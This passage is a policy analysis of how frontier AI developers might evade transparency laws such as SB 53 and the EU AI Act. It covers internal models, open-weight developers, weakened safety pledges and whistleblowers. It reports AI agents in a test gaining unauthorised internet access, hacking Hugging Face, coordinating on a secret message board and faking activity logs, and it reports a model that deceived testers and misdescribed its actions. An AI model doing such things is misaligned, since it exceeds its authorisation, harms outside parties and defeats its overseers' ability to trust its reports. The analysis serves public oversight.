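A developer can also escape some of the duties by not releasing a model. 机器之心 reported that charts published by Kaplan show three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that internal tests had shown these models were hard to contain or control. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

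The reported motive for keeping models in-house is fear of what they might do, and nobody in that account proposes doing so to avoid a transparency report. But a company can use an unreleased model to write code and speed up its own research, so it keeps much of the benefit while the public learns little about the risk.

California anticipated part of this problem. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that a large developer's framework must address the danger that a model used internally will circumvent the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state confidential summaries on internal use, which *SB 53* exempts from the state's Public Records Act, so outsiders can't get them through a records request. Both duties cover only frontier models, so a developer that trains a highly capable model with 8 × 10^25 operations and keeps it in-house doesn't have to send the state a summary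 or publish a report under SB 53.

In the summer of 2026, during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents obtained internet access without authorisation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a secret message board that some of them had set up, and 700 joined the attack. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

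It is unclear which threshold he meant. McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold, according to IT之家, but acknowledged that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use. The law's narrow definition of an incident could explain the outcome just as well, since Mission Local reported no deaths or injuries. But agents faked parts of their activity logs, so a stricter official might have argued that the clause on deceptive models applied. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures from Anthropic and Meta about agents breaking into outside systems.

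In Europe, the dispute is whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Zhang Ying reads this together with the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" and concludes that the duties to document, test and report depend on a model being released. On that reading, a laboratory could run a dangerous model internally for years without any obligation to the AI Office under these rules.

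Andrš (2026) disagrees in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, arguing that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. The question matters in practice because OpenAI's technical report found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face hack. The Commission's guidelines partly support her position because they count some purely internal use as placing a model on the market.

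The guidelines seem to exempt a model used only in experiments and to cover one that runs behind a commercial service. A model that writes much of the code for the company's next public model falls between these cases. A developer could call this research, and the Commission could reply that the public model depends on it. Neither the Act's definition nor the guidelines clearly settles whether such a model is exempt, and this kind of work is much of what the leading laboratories would want an internal model for.

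*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend when models break out of testing, though the EU maintains that its rules are adequate. By then, Google had also disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

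The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Some lawyers argue that the research exemption excludes such testing from the law.

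If that argument prevails, keeping a model in-house will be the easiest form of definitional avoidance available in Europe. A developer would not have to limit its training compute or give up European customers for its other products. If the Commission's broader reading holds, the developer would have to keep the model away from anything its products depend on, which would remove much of the reason for having it.

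### Foreign and open-weight developers

On mid-2025 figures, the state laws would not have covered any of the three Chinese developers among the twelve on Epoch AI's list: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu. Their largest listed models were trained with between 1.1 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 operations, enough for the European presumption but well short of the state laws' threshold of 10^26. These estimates are more than a year old, and some of the companies may have crossed that threshold since.

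DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of some widely used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, is not on the list. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that SB 53 would not have covered DeepSeek's latest models in 2025. Yet tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that those models were far more vulnerable than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic to hijacking (attempts to take over a model) and jailbreaking (attempts to talk it out of its safeguards). A safety report ought to reveal this kind of weakness, even though vulnerability to jailbreaking is not the same as catastrophic capability.

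DeepSeek did not arrange its business to escape a Californian statute, so its absence isn't arbitrage, but it could still let others engage in arbitrage. An American company could build its product on an uncovered open-weight model instead of training its own frontier model, offer customers much the same service and owe none of the frontier duties. The company would have to accept a model it did not design, which might be weaker. A developer already at the frontier would lose more than it gained, and avoiding a few safety documents is unlikely to change its decision. The switch is more plausible for a company that was undecided about training a large model.

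When a developer fine-tunes an existing model, SB 53 counts the original training run toward the total. A company that added 2 × 10^25 operations to an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 would therefore appear to have a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10^26, although it did less than a fifth of the computation itself. The original developer would remain uncovered. Most companies add far less computation when they adapt a model, and both they and the original developer would stay below the threshold.

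Even where the law applies, it can also be hard to enforce. A foreign company with offices and customers in New York or the EU has assets and sales there that penalties could reach, but one that only posts its model's parameters online may have neither. No order to the developer can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that countless open models are already freely available and that many come from overseas.

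Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would cover models of the size that ByteDance and Huawei had trained by mid-2025, if the companies offered them in the states concerned. It would probably still have missed DeepSeek's models. The European Commission could use its power of designation to cover such a developer without a new law.

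## Premise two: most covered developers already publish safety documents

A developer that avoids a transparency law saves only the cost of the extra work the law requires. Suppose a developer already spends $10 million a year testing its models for dangerous capabilities and writing up the results, because customers and staff expect it to, and the transparency laws add $1 million in filings and legal review. Avoiding the laws would save it only the $1 million, and cancelling a launch or moving a research team to do so would probably cost far more.

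This reasoning depends on what developers would do today without a law, and companies can change their voluntary practices. It also leaves out the liability that a legal duty adds.

California's legislature accepted much of the premise when it passed *SB 53*. It found that the major developers had already made frontier AI frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine state, international and industry schemes, the most demanding state bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law. The premise is therefore almost guaranteed to hold for the companies that legislators had in mind, because the laws that passed mirror what those companies already did.

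### Who had published what

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies signed safety commitments that included a promise to publish a framework for managing severe risks. Twelve did. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

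The companies that the state laws are likely to reach have a much better record. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of all twelve frameworks. His dates and those in METR's *Published company policies* show that xAI and the five companies Brookings named all had a framework before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

| Developer | Before SB 53 | Later versions |
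|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First policy in September 2023 | Separate compliance framework, December 2025; main policy rewritten, February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Version 2.0 by February 2025 | Version 3.1, 2026 |
| Meta | Version 1.1 by March 2025 | Version 2, 2026 |
| Microsoft | Version 1 by February 2025 | Revised version, February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | Separate governance framework, May 2026 |
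| xAI | Drafts in February 2025, full version in August | New versions in December 2025 and June 2026 |

Two of the six developers prepared new documents just before the law took effect. Anthropic announced its version on 19 December 2025 in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), and xAI's is dated 30 December. The other four entered 2026 with earlier frameworks. It is less clear whether those covered all ten topics California requires.

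The premise is much weaker at the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Of the twelve developers that Epoch AI listed above it, only Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI had published a safety framework. Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu had promised one in Seoul but not published it. Aramco, ByteDance and Huawei had not made the promise. Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, but a framework filed under the Code need not be public.

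The first two premises are therefore in tension. Lowering the American threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic has proposed, would cover more of the capable models that now fall outside the law, but it would also cover developers that have no public framework to build on. Those companies would have more to gain from avoiding the law than Anthropic or OpenAI does.

Even the leading companies publish system cards less consistently than frameworks. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published a model card in August. Under SB 53, either company would have owed a transparency report on the day of release if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations, as Epoch AI estimates it did for the earlier Grok-3. Writing the report a few weeks sooner costs almost nothing.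 But a company whose report is late must now hold back the model, and if it is racing competitors, that delay probably matters more than the expense.

### Publishing is not the same as publishing enough

The best-known measure of disclosure is a poor test of this premise. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on what they disclose about a flagship model and how they built it. The average was 40, down from 58 in the 2024 edition, although the two editions covered different sets of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, those two disclosed nothing about their models' risks or the steps they take to reduce them.

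IBM came first in the index without having a framework for severe risks. The index gives credit for disclosures that the American transparency laws don't require, such as information on training data and environmental impact. A company could score badly on it and still have most of the documents that California requires.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer, because it grades safety frameworks separately. The institute, a nonprofit focused on reducing large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas using 37 indicators. For their frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had published no framework but each received a D-, largely as credit for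 the Chinese regulations they operate under.

xAI, which had published four versions of its framework by then, scored only slightly higher than two companies that had published none. The grades are averages of expert judgement against an absolute standard, and a panel with other priorities might have given higher grades. The reviewers' specific complaints, which are easier to check, were that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

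Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A hypothetical company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the youth of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores.

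The frameworks are weakest in the areas an outsider would most need to hold a company to its word. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most wrote that they "may consider" important actions, including a pause in development, or would act "as appropriate". Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the companies wrote, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

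On the narrow question of arbitrage, these low scores support the sceptics. SB 53 sets no particular standard for the disclosures, as a California Assembly analysis points out, so a framework that Stelling and colleagues score at 18% may well satisfy the law. Companies have little reason to go out of their way to avoid such a light requirement.

*Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the questions that California still has to settle. New York's law, once in force, will require developers to describe their handling of the same topics "in detail". If a regulator interpreted those words strictly, most companies would have to write much more than they have volunteered, which would raise both compliance costs and the benefit to the public.

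### The first alleged breaches

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classed it as its first with "high" capability in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

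OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

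The critics have the stronger argument about timing. If a developer can decide what its framework means on the day it needs an exception, the framework does little to constrain it. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. SB 53's duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, although it based its defense on the wording and did not mention the threshold. The law's ban on misleading statements also exempts statements made in good faith.

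A company has no financial reason to escape a rule that it can satisfy by editing a paragraph. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting one passage of its framework before the launch and publishing a justification. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made much the same point when he called the alleged breach embarrassing, given how little SB 53 requires.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or penalty is publicly known. A second allegation came in September, when the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Later that month, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and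 Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). Mission Local reports that he has also announced an investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies tend to break commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The Midas Project is an advocacy organisation that looks for lapses, so its cases don't measure how often companies keep their commitments, but they do show that a published framework is weak evidence of what a company will do under commercial pressure.

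### Companies have been loosening their promises

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main framework, is the clearest example of a withdrawn commitment. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model reached a certain level of capability before the matching security measures were in place. It now says it will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

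Anthropic announced this change and defended it at length, arguing that its unilateral commitments should be realistic in the current environment and that some risks needed industry-wide action. This argument is serious because a pause by one careful company may achieve little if its competitors carry on. But the most demanding promise in the best-graded framework still lasted only until the company judged it too burdensome to keep.

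Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

Zhu measured the trend across companies. He followed individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and recorded whether each became stronger or weaker or disappeared. Of 306 commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, vanished or moved to another document. Some of the changes are small but telling:

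- Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly as AI progress at about twice the rate of 2020–2024. It removed the figure and now refers only to substantial acceleration from historical rates.
- Meta replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" as its response to a high-risk model.
- OpenAI dropped a commitment to continue enabling external research and government access, and kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation.
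- xAI had set a maximum rate of dishonest answers on a particular test. In June 2026 it replaced this with general criteria for acceptable risk.

Readers would have had trouble learning of many such changes from the companies. Zhu found that companies did not properly identify 64% of the substantive changes in the eight revisions that came with some explanation. The figure falls to 30% without the changes where the company named the general area but did not say what had happened to the commitment. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

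The 75% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no second person coded the material independently. The models agreed closely with his final codes on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, but much less well on whether the company had announced the change. He also counted changes that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others as weakenings. Excluding them lowers the 75% figure to 70%.

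This means sceptics can't infer the cost of compliance from what companies did in 2024. If companies do less voluntarily, a fixed legal duty requires more additional work from them. The effect is small at present, because a company that no longer wants to promise a pause can delete the promise and explain why.

### Duties with little precedent

The premise is weakest where the laws require something other than a framework or a system card. Companies did not routinely report their own accidents, for example. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI did not say until days later that its own models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that, at the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed a containment failure. The others may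 have had better controls or may have chosen not to disclose their failures.

Meta and Google later made their own disclosures. But Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to an earlier, undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Voluntary disclosure like this is selective, and a compulsory report burdens a company much more through embarrassment and legal exposure than through paperwork. A company could therefore have a real motive to keep an incident outside the legal definition even if it publishes excellent system cards. So far, California's definition has been narrow enough that companies haven't needed to try. That may change, since OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

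Summaries of risk from internal use are also new. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on what to include, and proposed that developers describe the model's capabilities, its uses, the safeguards and the governance around it. On *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page through which the state collects these reports, Cal OES asks only for a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer therefore has little to summarise if it does little assessment, although its framework must still explain how it handles the risk.

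Independent audits would be the biggest departure from current practice. CSIS reports that California legislators added outside review to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage, and that New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its audit requirement. Companies don't usually fight hard against things they already do, so this history suggests that they expect compulsory audits to be a burden.

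Developers have given outsiders access before, but on terms the developers set. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, investigate. Mission Local reports that the investigators could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

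Under the Illinois law, a developer will still choose and pay its auditor, so it could pick a friendly one, but it will not be able to exclude the most awkward questions the way OpenAI did. From 2028, the claim "we already do it" will be least true of this audit requirement.

### Does a binding framework reward vague promises?

SB 53 gives sceptics a good reply to the evidence of backsliding. Before 2026, a company could abandon its safety framework, or never write one, without legal consequences. The law ended that freedom for large developers, setting a legal minimum for the voluntary practice that the premise relies on.

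Fining developers for breaking their published commitments makes specific commitments riskier than vague ones. A developer that commits to pausing training when a model passes a stated test score can be fined up to $1 million if it is caught not pausing. If it writes that it "may consider" a pause, no one can prove a breach. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, which gives a cautious lawyer another reason to remove firm commitments.

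Zhu's data allow a rough test of whether legal force is driving companies towards vagueness. Weakening did not become more common after SB 53 took effect. Among commitments that changed, 78% became weaker in the six revisions completed before 2026, compared with 72% in the six completed afterwards. The later revisions also added 121 new commitments, compared with 52 in the earlier ones, though nearly half of the 121 came from Meta. With so few revisions, the difference between the two periods means little, and some of the later revisions respond to European rules or, for the Korean company Naver, to neither regime. The fairest reading is that companies were already loosening their promises, and that the law has made frameworks longer without stopping this.

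A few signs suggest that companies are reducing their commitments to the legal minimum. Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the interval in the EU's Code, and explained that it was aligning the schedule with regulatory obligations.

Anthropic's use of two documents may matter more. It has both a Responsible Scaling Policy and a compliance framework published for SB 53, and Zhu found that some security-audit commitments moved from the policy to the framework when Anthropic rewrote the policy. If only the compliance framework counts as the company's framework under California law, Anthropic could break a promise found only in the scaling policy without breaching the duty to follow its framework, though the ban on misleading statements might still apply. Anthropic had revised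 the compliance framework three times by July 2026. It lists the changes but has withdrawn the earlier texts, so outsiders can't check the list against them.

A developer that finds its obligations inconvenient can therefore rewrite the document that creates them, which is easier than relocating or withholding a model. New York could make this option less attractive after its law takes effect in January 2027, if the state's new office uses its rule-making power to require more precise reporting.

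## Premise three: visible evasion costs reputation and staff

The leading developers would save so little by avoiding the transparency laws that even a modest loss of goodwill or staff could outweigh the saving. For that to happen, someone must notice the avoidance, and customers, investors, employees or officials must care enough to act. Their reaction must also hurt the company more than avoiding the laws helped it.

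Suppose avoidance saves a developer $1 million, but an angry reaction would cost it $10 million in departing researchers and lost contracts. If the avoidance is public and has a 50% chance of provoking that reaction, the expected loss is $5 million, so complying is cheaper. If outsiders have only a 10% chance of noticing, the expected loss falls to $500,000, which is less than the developer saves. These figures are invented, but they show how the premise could hold for a withheld launch and fail for a model that stops just short of a compute threshold.

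### What outsiders notice

Customers quickly find out when a product isn't sold in their country, and a company can hardly hide a headquarters move. Anyone can spot a late system card by comparing its date with the release date. Training compute is much harder to see, as Anthropic's December disclosure about its own models showed.

Even after a notorious incident, outsiders depend heavily on what the company releases. On 10 August 2026, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had not released the logs of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI replied three weeks later, pointing to a conference presentation, a blog post and assessments by METR and Redwood Research. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) called this "insufficient" because the logs were still missing, but acknowledged that the reply revealed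 significant security errors. Pressure from Congress produced some disclosure, but outsiders still lacked the logs they needed to check OpenAI's account.

The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September that, according to new reporting and research, the company might have limited the independent audit and the agents' operation was broader than it had acknowledged. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI laboratories alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI admitted its part. But when a developer stops training just below a threshold, nobody has the reason to speak up that a hacked company has.

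### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on the initial training of models, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

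A resignation hurts a careless company most when the employee joins a more careful rival. Coxon had worked for two of the leading developers, trusted neither, and left the industry, so no competitor gained from his departure.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, although he believed it was trying its best. If a senior researcher can believe this and stay, a missing transparency report seems unlikely to drive many people out. A missing report might still matter more than its practical effects suggest, since staff who stay because they believe their employer means well could take a deliberate attempt to evade a safety law as evidence of bad faith.

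David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI relates more closely to the transparency laws. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not careful enough and that OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he also thought that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that the consequences of its failures were growing as the technology advanced. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

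OpenAI lost David Robinson, who had produced the kind of document that SB 53 requires, and his departure is about as direct an example of staff loss as one could find. But in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), he blamed the company's culture and didn't accuse it of evading a law. A company can have a bad safety culture and still file every report on time.

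### The dismissals at OpenAI

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three other safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, as reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over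 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, but it has not disclosed the specific reasons for the firings.

The researchers answered with a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model to the news site *The Information*, and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job.
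- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT department had not completed her request to remove it.
- Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. The letter adds that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

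*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) summarises the researchers' case as a claim that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken. Outsiders can't judge that claim without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. The three may have broken a rule, and the company might have overlooked the same breach by less troublesome employees.

The dismissals probably make evasion harder to notice, whichever side is right. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong has reason to say less to outside evaluators. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or greatly restricting outside auditors' access.

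### How large is the staff penalty?

We can't calculate a departure rate from two resignations and three dismissals. Measuring the penalty would require comparing a developer's departures before and after a lapse with those at a rival that had no lapse. Frontier developers don't routinely publish the figures needed for this, and even with them, the comparison would be complicated because pay, share sales and ordinary quarrels also affect departures. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because people who leave quietly don't appear in the news.

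Leaving can hurt the employee more than the employer. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Senate in September 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity in the company unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The people best placed to embarrass a company may also hold the most shares in it. AI whistleblowers who testified to Congress or signed a well-known open letter in 2024 have continued their careers, but some who exposed practices at Meta faced years of unemployment.

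### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did cancel a major launch that autumn. GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, was due in October 2026, but it proved more deceptive in tests and sometimes described its actions inaccurately (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not quite met the company's bar for staying within its authorisation and for describing its work to users.

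Neither Jain's explanation nor the rest of that account mentions a staff protest or a threat to resign. The news also broke on 28 September, before the dismissals became public and before Robinson's essay. Safety staff presumably influenced the decision through their ordinary work on tests and standards. The Hugging Face hack and the criticism that followed may have made OpenAI apply those standards more strictly, but public information isn't enough to distinguish that effect from the effect of the test results.

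OpenAI also cancelled the release everywhere, not just in one jurisdiction. The case is decent evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons, but it has almost no bearing on whether staff would punish a company for arbitrage.

### Who punishes a damaged reputation?

In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a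 week.

By early December the statement was less than three weeks old, too recent for sales or staffing figures to show an effect. Anthropic's planned share offering will give investors a chance to react, though the share price will also depend on revenue, competition and market conditions.

It is awkward for the premise that critics targeted Anthropic, which had the highest-graded safety framework in the Future of Life Institute's index and had announced and defended the change they cited. A company that quietly deletes a promise gives critics less evidence to cite. If companies are blamed more for announcing a retreat than for staying silent about it, fear of blame may lead them to be vaguer.

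As far as is known, officials have reacted more forcefully than customers or investors. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. A lawsuit is a legal penalty, not a purely reputational one, but public criticism can help bring one about. Such a lawsuit gives developers a reason to make truer safety claims, but also a reason to make fewer of them.

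Meta's refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice shows that a company can openly defy a safety regime. Criticism did not persuade it to sign, and a refusal presented as a matter of principle may even win support from people who share the company's objection. But Meta has kept updating its own safety framework, so it was not rejecting disclosure itself.

Criticism has sometimes coincided with better disclosure, as with xAI's belated model card for Grok 4 and OpenAI's decision to bring in outside investigators after the Hugging Face hack. Either company may have planned the step anyway. Both steps were small sacrifices compared with giving up a product.

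### Anger over safety is not anger over arbitrage

Coxon objected to a race, Robinson objected to a culture, and the statement on Anthropic was about self-improving AI and a broken promise. Bonta's lawsuit is about deception and danger. None of these complaints is about a company moving its operations, withholding a product from one market or designing a model to stay below a threshold.

People who are angry about danger might be just as angry about arbitrage that increased it. If a developer moved its training abroad to hide a model's ability to help build weapons, its researchers would see that as much more serious than tax planning. But most arbitrage would be less newsworthy, such as a decision to end a training run at 95% of the threshold.

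The nearest evidence on relocation comes from October 2025, when California Attorney General Bonta announced the outcome of negotiations over OpenAI's restructuring. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's concessions, including a commitment to remain in California and promises about safety and the use of charitable assets. Former employees and independent experts had written an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

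The sceptics can fairly count this as a case in which leaving California would now mean breaking a public promise. But the former employees' letter was not the only cause. Bonta said his office had been investigating for a year and a half, so the investigation began in about the spring of 2024, before the letter was published in 2025. He also had leverage that a state lacks over most developers, because OpenAI's plan involved charitable assets.

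### Can whistleblowers expose hidden evasion?

Everything so far concerns conduct that became public. The threat of losing reputation and staff doesn't deter evasion that outsiders can't see, and it gives a company that wants to avoid the rules a reason to prefer hidden methods. Sceptics can reply that employees plan each training run and decide when to stop it, so they may expose hidden evasion if the law protects them when they speak.

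California's general whistleblower law, as summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, bars retaliation against employees who report information that they have reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of the law. SB 53 adds protection for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may also report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

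Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the company must give monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly updates to its board. The law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify who made a report, which is easier when fewer people may use the channel.

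The San Francisco Public Press is more critical of the law, saying that SB 53 protects only staff in narrow safety roles and only after harm has occurred, except for predicted catastrophes. The Institute for Law & AI has the better reading, because the general law already protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53, such as a missing transparency report. But the Public Press is right that legislators narrowed the bill days before it passed. Early drafts also protected contractors, board members and corporate officers. Federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors and let them report any safety hazard.

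Applied to attempts to escape the transparency laws, the California rules as the Institute for Law & AI describes them would work roughly like this:

| What an insider reports to the attorney general | Any employee | Covered employee | Contractor or outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company hid that a model exceeded 10^26 operations and published no transparency report | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
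| The company failed to report a critical safety incident | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| A frontier model poses a catastrophic danger, but the company has broken no law | Not protected | Protected | Not protected |
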